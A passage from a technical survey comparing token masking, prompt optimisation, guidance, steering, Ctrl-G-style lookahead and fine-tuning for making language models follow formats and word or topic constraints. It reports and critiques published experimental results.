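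In their tests of the prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 71.5% when the prompt described the JSON and 4.6% when it didn't, under the same mask. The instruction-trained version scored 73.7% with the description and 70.9% without it, and Phi-3 did better without it. Adding up to nine worked examples to the prompt raised average scores more with the mask than without. A developer who masks a small model should therefore describe the format and include several examples, then check that both help that model.

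### Replacing the mask with a better prompt

If the prompt matters this much, a good enough prompt might make the mask unnecessary. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, tested this with AloLab, their own system for improving prompts. It needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities and works in rounds:

1. The model answers a set of practice problems, and a program checks each reply for valid JSON and a correct answer.
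2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the replies and identifies recurring failures.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrites the prompt to prevent them.

After three rewrites, AloLab keeps whichever prompt did best on a separate set of problems. Galeone and colleagues measured output accuracy, the share of replies that are both correct and valid JSON. These are the results on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, in per cent:

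| Model | Simple hand-written prompt | Mask | AloLab prompt, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 52.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 15.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 32.8 | 85.8 |

The comparison is biased against masking because the prompts in the masked runs did not describe the format. This seems to have hurt Gemma in particular, since 52.4% of its masked replies were exact duplicates. Galeone and colleagues did not test the AloLab prompt together with a mask, though many developers would want to know how that combination performs.

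A simpler fix would also have produced some of AloLab's gains. With the hand-written prompt, Gemma put all its JSON inside a Markdown code fence, so every reply failed the check. AloLab added an instruction not to use a fence. But 88.4% of the fenced replies contained the right answer, so a short program that removed the fence would have done about as well. GPT-4o also fenced its JSON. AloLab raised its output accuracy from 0% to 95.2%, but 95.7% of its original answers were already correct apart from the fence.

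On MATH, a harder set of problems, the hand-written prompt suggested LaTeX for fractions and roots, and the backslashes often broke Llama's JSON. AloLab replaced this suggestion with an instruction to write "3/4" or "sqrt(5)". In one run, this raised the share of valid replies from 47.4% to 77.9% and output accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%.

Even then, more than a fifth of the replies were invalid. The optimiser can also fail to improve on the hand-written prompt, as it did in one of five runs with Qwen on GSM8K. When Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, rewrote the prompts for Llama, average output accuracy on GSM8K was 61.0%, and three of five runs ended below 50%. The search also takes thousands of model calls for each model and task, though only once. An optimised prompt can replace a mask if the program can retry invalid replies, but the developer still needs the mask if every reply has to be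 valid.

#### The speed of masking

Galeone and colleagues give latency as another reason to prefer prompts. Their masked replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as replies to a bare question, while AloLab's took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long on GSM8K. In other measurements, masks slowed replies far less. In Ray's calendar test, a reply took 1.69 seconds with the mask and 1.63 without.

The time that masking adds depends heavily on the software. Chavan found that XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to prepare a schema, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It then slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the five models. Masking can also save time, because when the schema allows only one continuation, the software can insert it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025)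 reports that masking can speed up generation by 50%.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works out before generation which tokens each parser state would accept. At each step, the method checks the parser state once and looks up the mask of accepted tokens, instead of checking each of Llama 3's 128,000 or so tokens. It computes masks up to 30 times faster than earlier software for JSON and up to 700 times faster for programming languages, and total speed comes close to that of unmasked generation. Preparing a complex grammar can still take a lot of computation, but developers can share the result.

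The slowdown that Galeone and colleagues measured is therefore probably specific to their set-up. It may reflect longer replies from models that didn't know the format, as well as the time spent on masking. For ordinary JSON, latency is now a weak reason to avoid masking.

### Reasoning before the mask

Ray's arithmetic problems show why the position of the reasoning matters. Suppose a box holds 17 red balls and 25 blue ones, and Sam adds 8 red balls and removes 6 blue ones. The model has to say how many are left. With only an answer field, the correct reply is:

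`{"answer": 44}`

The model has to produce 44 straight after the field name. It cannot write down the intermediate totals of 42 and 50, and the mask would accept either of them as the final answer. Adding a reason field gives it room to work:

`{"reason": "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 8 = 50, 50 - 6 = 44", "answer": 44}`

Now each step is a small sum, and the model can copy the last result into the answer field. This works only if the reason field comes first. The model must also fit its working into a quoted value, without raw line breaks. In the third arrangement, it reasons in prose and the mask starts at the brace:

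`There are 17 + 25 = 42 balls. Adding 8 makes 50, and removing 6 leaves 44. {"answer": 44}`

Ray compared similar arrangements on four small models. Accuracy was 26.8% with only an answer field, 36.5% with a reason field and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before a second step formatted the answer as JSON. The last two figures differ by about 17 replies out of 400, so the test is stronger evidence for allowing reasoning than for keeping it outside the JSON.

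#### The theorem and algorithm in CRANE

Banerjee and colleagues explain the weakness of answer-only formats with a theorem. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A finite grammar permits only a finite set of replies, which limits their length and therefore the number of layers the model can apply in sequence. A 32-layer model that answers in one token has 32 sequential steps after reading the problem, however long the problem is. Some problems, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps, probably need more sequential steps as they grow. If so, no model of fixed depth could solve every case within a finite grammar.

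The theorem does not cover a JSON schema with a text field of unlimited length, because that grammar is not finite. It also does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose on short problems, which may need fewer steps than the limit allows.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that adding suitable rules to the grammar, so that reasoning can come before the answer, always preserves the model's ability to reason. Their algorithm, CRANE, applies this by switching the mask on and off. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, a pair of angle brackets, and the mask then applies until the closing marker. The mask can therefore constrain formulas inside the reasoning as well as the final one.

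CRANE reports gains of up to 10 points over other methods on symbolic mathematics and logic. On GSM-Symbolic, where the answer is a formula, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% with a mask throughout, 30% when it reasoned without a mask and 33% with CRANE. The method depends on the model putting its final answer between the markers, which only the prompt encourages it to do. The grammar must also include every operation the model needs.

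#### Starting the mask with a trigger

In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), leaves all the reasoning unmasked. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then applies the mask until the JSON answer is complete.

Accuracy can depend heavily on what triggers the mask. One version started the mask at either an opening brace or the token that marks the end of a reply. But a brace can appear in the middle of the reasoning, for example in mathematical notation, and the mask then cuts the reasoning short. Nguyen and colleagues call this premature triggering. Qwen3.5 9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with both triggers and 93.4% with only the end-of-reply token. With that token alone, the model finishes its explanation and then adds the JSON instead of stopping, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

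In-Writing also scored higher than ordinary prose replies, but the reasoning in both was identical, so the improvement came from extracting the answers more reliably. The more useful comparison is with reasoning inside JSON. In their later study, Nguyen and colleagues masked the output in both arrangements and restricted the answer to a whole number. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

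| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Prose first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.9 | 93.9 |

Eight of the nine models did better with prose first, and Gemma 2 9B did equally well either way. The gain was largest for models for which the problems were hard. But the gain does not extend to every task. In the earlier study, Qwen3.5 2B tracked shuffled objects correctly 61.7% of the time when it reasoned inside JSON and 50.5% with In-Writing.

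In-Writing appears to beat CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, scoring 59% against 33% with Llama 3.1 8B. But Nguyen and colleagues marked their own outputs by hand and ignored differences between types of division and rounding, because they considered many of the reference answers faulty. They took CRANE's scores from its original paper, so the difference in marking could account for some of the gap.

The final copying step can also go wrong. In one reply, the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the JSON contained 52, perhaps because the mask did not allow a comma in the number. The $52,500 was already wrong, but the same truncation could make a correct answer wrong.

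#### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues use draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then, in a completely separate stage, the masked reply. This resembles the two-pass method that Lee and colleagues tested.

In the example with the balls, a draft that ends with "leaves 44" makes 44 a very likely value for the answer field. If the second prompt asks for JSON, the opening brace should be likely too. The mask then removes little probability, so it causes little distortion. If the draft is wrong, the second stage would probably copy its mistake.

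Chavan suggests that a draft could restore the missing email call in the two-function task. This is untested, and Qwen3 0.6B left out the call even without a mask, so its draft might leave it out too.

Adding a reasoning step can lower scores on tasks that need little reasoning. Schall and de Melo added a thinking field before the answer on SQuAD, and all eleven models scored lower. Phi-3 fell from 63.2% to 36.8%, while the instruction-trained Llama lost only about two points. If the 64-token limit still applied, the explanation may have left too few tokens for the answer. Otherwise, the result suggests that small models are better at finding a phrase in a passage when the output has only an answer field.

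*Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025) describes a system that generates one output with a mask and one without, then uses a second, trained model to merge them. The two outputs tend to contain different mistakes, and the merged result beat earlier methods at extracting facts from text. The system requires training data and three rounds of generation, so it is much more resource-intensive than adding a short masked answer to the end of a reply.

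## Comparisons of decoding, prompting and fine-tuning on topic, tone and required words

A required format mostly affects the shape of an answer, whereas a required topic, tone or word affects what the sentences are about. Control that is too weak leaves the requirement unmet, and control that is too strong can make the text repetitive or incoherent. Some experiments vary the strength of one method to find the point where the text starts to get worse, and others compare decoding, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task.

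### Varying the strength of guidance

In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) varied the strength of soft guidance on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. This kind of model fills in a row of blanks, called masks, step by step. These masks are unrelated to token masking.

At every step, the model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The decoder then multiplies the probability with the prompt by the following factor and rescales:

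(probability with the prompt / probability without the prompt)ʷ

The exponent w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the model still sees the prompt but gets no extra push towards it.

Suppose the prompt asks for the word "snow", and at one blank the decoder must choose between "snow" and "ground". "Snow" has a probability of 20% with the prompt and 5% without it. A weight of 0.5 raises its probability from 20% to 35%, and a weight of 4 raises it to 99%. The decoder applies the same rule at every blank, so a large weight can put "snow" in places where it doesn't fit.

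The experiment covered 13 sets of 200 prompts, with 24 outputs for every prompt at each of nine weights from 0 to 4. For seven of the sets, Zhou and colleagues also measured perplexity on a smaller sample, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. Each cell below gives the share of outputs that met the constraint, followed by their perplexity:

| Constraint | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
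| 3 keywords | 69%, 43 | 86%, 32 | 77%, 37 | 84%, 45 | 77%, 124 |
| 5 keywords | 32%, 38 | 65%, 30 | 66%, 36 | 62%, 50 | 60%, 110 |
| 10 keywords | 38%, 40 | 64%, 32 | 69%, 37 | 73%, 51 | 63%, 128 |
| Length | 33%, 255 | 88%, 121 | 79%, 125 | 81%, 257 | 57%, 1,364 |
| Sentiment | 59%, 84 | 67%, 31 | 65%, 36 | 64%, 53 | 58%, 132 |

In all seven sets, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, and at a weight of 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times as high. Success with three or four keywords also peaked at 0.5, so weak guidance improved both measures compared with no guidance.

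A real trade-off appears only at higher weights, and only for some constraints. With ten keywords, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased success by nine points but also raised perplexity from 32 to 51. Raising it further to 4 made both worse, which fits the theory that too large a weight overshoots the target distribution. When the constraint was to avoid commas, success kept rising up to a weight of 3.5, so no single weight suits every constraint.

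These averages combine prompts on which guidance had very different effects. Across the 13 sets, 62% of prompts benefited from guidance, 23% already succeeded without it, 9% did worse with it and 4% almost never succeeded at any weight. The proportions were similar for Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model.

Most of the benefit of guidance also came early in generation. With the weight at 2, Zhou and colleagues switched guidance off at a point estimated separately for each prompt. For the typical prompt, this was 16% to 42% of the way through, depending on the constraint, when many of the blanks were still empty. Compared with full guidance, average success fell by at most 2.4 points on any set, and on sentiment it rose by 4.2. These averages include prompts for which guidance stayed on to the end. Among the prompts where it stopped early, the largest loss was 3.3 points.

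Perplexity fell on 11 of the 12 sets where the comparison was possible, for example from 46 to 34 with three keywords and from 228 to 122 with a required length. Much of the loss of fluency at this weight thus came from guidance that no longer helped. Finding the right point for a prompt takes many trial runs. A trained predictor could replace the trials, but it failed on types of constraint missing from its training data.

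Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, also found that moderate guidance can make text more predictable. Their model uses diffusion to plan the meaning of the next passage, then writes the passage from left to right. Raising the weight on the prompt from 1 (no extra guidance, in their notation) to 2 lowered perplexity from 36.1 to 29.8 without changing the variety of the vocabulary.

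They then used a small classifier to push the plan towards negative sentiment or away from toxicity. At the same level of control, perplexity was lower than with DExperts, an older method that fine-tunes separate language models to guide the choice of words. With strong guidance, the model wrote almost no positive text and still had lower perplexity than GPT-2 Large, the model it was built on. But it had also trained on about 16 billion additional tokens, which may account for some of the improvement.

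Both studies measured fluency by perplexity, which favours predictable text. A model that repeats one phrase over and over can score very well.

### Adding a topic and removing toxicity

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and activation steering, using an LLM judge to rate fluency directly. Steering changes a model's activations and doesn't block tokens, so the results don't show how a token mask would perform.

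They tested three steering methods, which all learn from a set of texts with the wanted property and a set without it:

- CAA (contrastive activation addition) averages the difference between the activations for the two sets and adds it at every new token.
- ITI (inference-time intervention) trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and pushes the model along the direction that separates them.
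- Linear AcT learns a linear function that moves the activations for one set towards those for the other.

The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. In the first task, the model had to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, socks or golf, in its reply to a general request such as "Describe a place". The prompting condition used a prompt that described the model as specialising in the concept, while SFT used 400 sentences about the concept as training data. Each combination of concept, method and model produced 1,000 replies of up to 100 tokens. The judge, OLMo 2 32B, scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for how well it followed the request.

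Steering could add the concept to base models' replies, but fluency then dropped sharply and the replies often didn't address the request. SmolLM3 under Linear AcT, for instance, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and SFT beat all three on both the concept and fluency, as in the earlier benchmark AxBench. After SFT on carrots, even the smallest Qwen3 model answered a request for a myth with a literary story about a lone carrot that thrives in the dark.

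Steering barely raised the concept scores of the instruction-tuned models, though their replies stayed fluent and followed the request. This limits the method's practical use, since most chatbots run on instruction-tuned models. Steering also became less effective as the Qwen3 models grew, while prompting became more effective. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best steering settings for each model and goal. Stronger settings might have raised the instruction-tuned models' scores further, though perhaps with the same loss of fluency as in the base models.

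The ranking reversed in the second task, which used prompts designed to provoke toxic text. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or SFT did, often by a wide margin, and they had some effect even on instruction-tuned models. In the prompting condition, an instruction to be kind or to avoid harmful language came before the provocative text, so the model may have followed the provocative text because it was more specific and more recent.

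It is unclear how much steering lowered the quality of replies when it was used to reduce toxicity, because the reported fluency scores come from the task of adding concepts. The judge's safety training also often kept it from rating how well replies followed the toxic prompts, so a steered model could have earned a good toxicity score by changing the subject. It is also unclear how well steering controls tone, which Liang and colleagues consider one of its strengths, because toxicity was the only property the study tried to remove and the 60 concepts were mostly concrete things.

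#### Perplexity and judged fluency

To check the judge, Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 of the replies without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores matched the judge's 85% of the time for fluency and 84% for the presence of the concept, but only 69% for following the request. Many of the disagreements were over replies that merely elaborated on the request, such as a definition of "belief" in answer to "Explain a belief". The judge gave these replies full marks, but the researchers did not.

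They then compared the judge's average scores with measures that are easier to compute, across 48 combinations of model and method. Perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with judged fluency. For example, a loop that began "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3 because each repetition is easy to predict. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is grammatical, but it had a perplexity of 50.3 because it is short and unusual. SFT tended to produce original, descriptive sentences, which raised its perplexity even though its text was fluent.

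The best low-compute measure of fluency was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Its correlation with the judge's scores was 0.81. The ratio worked well because the main failure was repetition. It would not detect some other failures, since a list of random words has a perfect score. Automatic measures of the concept's presence and of toxicity correlated even more strongly with the judge's scores, at 0.97 and 0.96.

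The zero correlation comes from comparing different methods and models, which vary in style as well as fluency. Perplexity may be more informative when only the strength of one method changes, as in the LLaDA experiment. The rise from 32 to 124 in that experiment probably reflects worse text, because there is no obvious reason stronger guidance would make writing more original. The smaller drop at a weight of 0.5 is less certain to reflect better text, since slightly more repetition could also lower perplexity.

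### Looking ahead to a required word

A token mask is poorly suited to enforcing a required word, because the word can still appear later after almost any next token. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that must end with "in the park". An existing masking tool produced a string of unrelated words ending in "an heavily secured.in the park". The paper's system, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park."

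Ctrl-G works in three steps:

1. It trains a hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. This simpler model moves through a series of hidden states and emits one token from each. Training takes place once per language model, whatever the constraint.
2. It turns the constraint into a finite automaton. To require the phrase "gets cold", for example, the automaton needs three states: one for text without the phrase, one for text that has just reached "gets", and one for text that contains the whole phrase.
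3. At each position, it multiplies the language model's probability for a token by the hidden Markov model's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the automaton.

This estimate approximates future validity, and it is quick to calculate because the hidden Markov model is simple. Dang and colleagues use the same kind of model to correct the distortion that masks cause.

Suppose the text so far is "A man and a woman are", and the language model gives "married" a probability of 0.5 and "walking" 0.3. If the estimated chance of ending with "in the park" is 0.002 after "married" and 0.02 after "walking", multiplying the two gives 0.001 for "married" and 0.006 for "walking". "Walking" is now six times as likely as "married", whereas a mask would have left "married" ahead. Ctrl-G also guarantees the constraint, because a token gets an estimate of zero if no valid ending can follow it within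 the maximum length. A poor hidden Markov model would make the wording worse but would not break this guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model must write a natural sentence that uses three to five given words in any form. All the methods ran on GPT-2 Large. They measured quality with BLEU-4, which counts the four-word sequences an output shares with human-written sentences. Ctrl-G used every required word in 100% of its sentences and scored 31.5 on BLEU-4, compared with 47.0% and 24.6 for FUDGE, Yang and Klein's classifier method, and 98.8% and 28.2 for A\*esque, a search-based decoder. Unlike Ctrl-G, the other two used a base model trained on the keyword task. Among these decoders, better adherence did not require worse text.

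In a second test, people rated passages that models inserted into or added to a story, with required phrases and a required length. An output counted as satisfactory only if it was fluent and met every constraint. Ctrl-G on TÜLU 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had a satisfaction rate more than 30% higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4's writing got worse as the constraints became more complex, while Ctrl-G's stayed good. With no constraints, the two models were equally good at inserting text. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

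*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) applies a similar idea to a diffusion model that refines a numerical draft of the whole text. At any stage, the draft implies a probability for every token at every position, and an automaton can use these probabilities to calculate the chance that the text would be valid. In the paper's example, the only valid outputs are "cat" and "cut". The draft gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in second, and "t" 0.5 in third. The chance of a valid word is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28, and the sampler shifts the draft to raise it.

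Across 180 patterns for JSON and ordinary text, the method met the constraint 68% to 96% of the time with only a small rise in perplexity. It needs no separate classifier for each constraint. Unlike Ctrl-G, it doesn't guarantee that the output meets the constraint, because it pushes the draft towards valid text without blocking invalid tokens. Kim and colleagues still report better adherence and better text than from token masking on left-to-right models of comparable capacity. Those models sometimes reached the token limit before completing the pattern.

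### Requiring two kinds of word at once

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared Ctrl-G with fine-tuning on a task meant to reduce gender stereotypes. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. The sentence had to include at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident" or "ambitious", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring" or "loyal". That allows 100 different pairs of words. The main results were:

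| Method | Model | Sentences with both kinds of word | Distinct word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | GPT-2 Large | 100% | 13 | 29.5 |
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.87% | 100 | 67.8 |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | about 4.5% | 24 | 76.8 |
| Prompt that omits the requirement | GPT-4o | 0% | 0 | about 65 |

Mahesh concludes that preference training cannot teach a model to meet two requirements at once, because a preference pair shows only that one sentence is better than another. In Mahesh's view, the model needs explicit examples, as in SFT.

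The experiment does not support such a general claim. Containing both kinds of word is a single yes-or-no property of a sentence, and nothing in the DPO formula prevents a model from learning to favour it. The low score may instead reflect how rarely the original model wrote such sentences. If it wrote one in every 1,000 attempts, 4.5% would be a 45-fold increase.

The training pairs may also have contrasted the wrong kinds of sentences. The preferred sentences contained both kinds of word, and the rejected ones were unbalanced. In the example Mahesh gives, the rejected sentence uses only agentic words. Yet 66% of the DPO model's sentences contained neither kind. If the pairs included no such sentences, the model was never trained to avoid them. Mahesh also applied DPO directly to the instruction-tuned model, although developers often run SFT first, and used a quarter of the SFT learning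 rate. This DPO recipe failed, but a different one might work.

SFT had an easier task than its score suggests. A program wrote its 750 training examples by filling 18 sentence templates with trait words, so the model could succeed by learning the templates. The 100 distinct pairs may largely reflect how the program mixed the words, and they don't show that the sentences were varied. The model also applied the pattern to new occupations. Only about 20 of its 15,000 sentences failed. If the sentences were spread evenly over the 20 occupations, compliance on the five that were absent from training must have been above 99%, even if all the failures were among those five.

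Ctrl-G probably produced only 13 pairs because Mahesh used beam search, which tends to return the same few probable phrases, such as "confident and caring". The standard Ctrl-G algorithm draws tokens at random and would probably produce more pairs. The comparison also can't separate the effect of decoding from the effect of the base model, because GPT-2 Large is much older than Llama 3.1 8B and has about a tenth as many parameters.

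The fluency results are also hard to interpret. Mahesh writes in the abstract that Ctrl-G severely reduces fluency, but Ctrl-G's perplexity was less than half that of SFT. This comparison favours Ctrl-G because Mahesh measured perplexity with a GPT-2 model, and Ctrl-G used beam search on GPT-2 Large, which selects text that such a model assigns high probability. Mahesh did not collect human ratings of fluency, so the experiment doesn't establish which method wrote more fluent sentences.

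Finally, the study does not test prompting fairly. Every method used the same prompt, which asked for natural English of a certain length and did not mention trait words. GPT-4o used a trait word of either kind in only 12.8% of its sentences, which is expected because the prompt did not ask for them.

A second baseline was supposed to generate many sentences and keep those with at least one trait word. Its reported rate for GPT-4o was 12.75%, but the rate for sentences that passed this filter should have been 100%. The study did not test the obvious alternative of listing the words in the prompt, checking each sentence and retrying the failures.

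### Stating the requirement in the prompt as well

Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, compared prompting, decoding and a combination of the two on Llama 2 7B. A declarative constraint states what must be true of an output without specifying how to achieve it. They used the keyword sets from CommonGen and did not test fine-tuning.

The study tried two decoders. NeuroLogic is a form of beam search that penalises partial sentences for missing keywords but does not guarantee that the keywords appear. Sequential Monte Carlo ran several masked replies in parallel and forced the keywords into each. In the decoder-only condition, the prompt did not mention the keywords. These are some of the results with a short instruction and two worked examples as the prompt. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure overlap with sentences written by people and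 run from 0 to 100.

| Method | All keywords used | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 31.3 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| NeuroLogic only | 0% | 10.1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo only | 100% | 23.1 | 2.6 | 22.9 |
| Prompt and NeuroLogic | 75.5% | 39.4 | 19.8 | 5.1 |
| Prompt and sequential Monte Carlo | 100% | 28.6 | 6.2 | 30.0 |

Prompting alone produced better text than either decoder alone, but sequential Monte Carlo had much better adherence. NeuroLogic failed completely on its own, but combined with the prompt it roughly doubled adherence and improved the text. The prompt makes sentences with the keywords more probable, which gives the decoder good candidates to choose from. Running more replies in parallel could not replace the prompt, since going from 8 to 32 did not change the quality of the sequential Monte Carlo output.

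Combining prompting with guided decoding did not always help. With sequential Monte Carlo, mentioning the keywords in the prompt improved the text, but ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 remained lower than with the prompt alone. The prompt's wording also mattered. One prompt listed every permitted form of each keyword, as in "dog or dogs", and included no worked examples. With this prompt alone, 11.1% of sentences contained all the keywords, but adding NeuroLogic reduced that to 1.0% and lowered ROUGE-L from 22.8 to 15.4. Mousavi and Termehchy suggest that such structured prompts give the decoder poorer probabilities.

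LLaDA, which is newer than Llama 2 and similar in size, also often failed to include several keywords when prompted without guidance. It met the constraint in 69% of outputs with three keywords and in 32% with five.

Retrying the prompt until a sentence contains all the keywords might have competed with both decoders. At a success rate of 38.7%, a model needs about 2.6 attempts on average, which would take Llama 2 about 4.7 seconds in this set-up. That is slightly faster than the prompt with NeuroLogic and about six times faster than the prompt with sequential Monte Carlo. The estimate assumes that all keyword sets are equally hard, but for the hardest ones, a decoder that forces the keywords would probably be quicker.

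## Training experiments: fine-tuning for constraints and its cost in quality

A developer who can change a model's weights can train it to meet a constraint on its own, leaving little for a decoding mask to correct. This has worked well for fixed formats for years. Training becomes riskier when the reward depends only on meeting the constraint, because the model may learn to meet it with worse answers.

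### Fine-tuning in place of a mask

In *Long-Form Speech Translation through Segmentation with Finite-State Decoding Constraints*, McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used language models to divide speech transcripts into sentences before translation. The model had to copy the transcript word for word and insert a marker at each sentence boundary. In one approach, they left the weights of Google's PaLM unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. With greedy decoding, 14.5% of outputs from the 8-billion-parameter PaLM kept exactly the original words. The 62-billion-parameter version reached 85.9%. T5 base, which has 220 million parameters, reached 99.4% after full fine-tuning.

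In experiments by McCarthy and colleagues, fine-tuning did not make the content worse, because the training examples showed correct boundaries as well as the correct format. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 0.764 for boundary placement with a soft prompt and a mask, and 0.820 after fine-tuning. The researchers still wanted a constraint to catch the last few malformed outputs. For T5 base, repairing the output after generation worked as well as masking.

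Adding a mask to a fine-tuned model helps less as the training data grows. Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022), in *BenchCLAMP*, fine-tuned five models to turn sentences into formal representations such as SQL queries. Masking raised accuracy by 2.7% on average after training on 500 examples, and by less than 1% after training on the full datasets. More data helped far more than masking did. On one set of calendar requests, T5 base scored 38.2% after 500 examples, 41.6% with a mask added, and 67.5% after 5,000 examples without a mask.

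Masking sometimes lowered the score. When the largest model, T5-3B, was trained on all the data, masking reduced its score on commands for a digital assistant from 86.3% to 85.6%. Roy and colleagues had derived the grammar from the training examples, and it excluded 3.4% of the correct answers in the test set, so the proof that masking does no harm did not apply.

#### Learning to follow any schema

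Software now often supplies a different JSON schema with each request, so a model has to learn to follow schemas in general. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas from the web to train and test this ability. Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 36.5% of the test schemas before training, 60.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 79.7% after reinforcement learning.

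They turned to reinforcement learning because they could not produce enough valid example outputs for the complex schemas. Their checker gave partial credit for the share of a reply that was correct, and the model also learned to write short comments about the structure before filling in the fields. In short training runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, a pass-or-fail reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding partial credit raised it to 35.6%, and adding the comments instead of partial credit raised it to 44.9%.

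Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves a model's general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, but their results support this for the 8-billion-parameter model and not for the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which it had to answer in a schema, was 71.8% before training, 67.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 70.7% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning without extra chat, reasoning and function-calling data lowered it to 58.9%. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 58.0% after reinforcement learning.

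#### Fine-tuning and masking on the same task

Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, compared both methods on copying the contents of a report into JSON. They built 18,560 training examples from spreadsheets. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed the JSON, and a program discarded any example with a JSON value that did not appear in the table. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, in per cent:

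| Model | Output follows the schema | Correct values | Entire output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mask | 92.1 | 69.1 | 38.4 |
| Untrained, mask | 95.2 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| Fine-tuned, no mask | 98.2 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuned, mask | 94.1 | 88.5 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning improved both the structure and the contents. A decoding mask could not match this gain because it cannot supply a value that the model has missed.

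The fine-tuned model followed the schema less often with the mask on. This harm is harder to explain, because a correct mask never makes a valid reply less likely. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the grammar blocked correct tokens that the trained model would have written. If so, the masking software was at fault, perhaps because it accepted only one order of fields, as may have happened in Ray's calendar test. The software also could not process 53 of the 851 test schemas, and the rows for the untrained model exclude these. A developer with a well-trained model should therefore check whether the mask still helps.

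The results depended heavily on the training data. The same model, trained in the same way on three other JSON datasets, followed the schema 7 to 48 percentage points less often than before training and got 9 to 35 points fewer values right. The comparison favours the spreadsheet examples, because the test set came from the same source. On real tax forms, procurement schedules and similar documents, training on those examples raised schema compliance from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered the share of correct values from 39.1% to 34.5%.

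Such training can take fairly little computing time. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow schemas in about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs and 3 hours on a single A100. The trained model then runs without a mask, which would slow it down. In the tests by Ahn and colleagues, the mask added about 9% to the untrained model's typical response time.

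### Rewarding constraint satisfaction

A reward based on a program's check can cover many constraints besides formats. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary requests and added one or more constraints to each, such as a word count, a number of highlighted passages or a list of keywords. The model then wrote 16 replies to every prompt. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the replies to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a reply is:

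reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

vᵢ is the result of the program's check on constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ set how much that constraint counts. If every constraint counts for one point, a reply that meets four out of five scores 4. The score does not depend on whether the reply answers the request.

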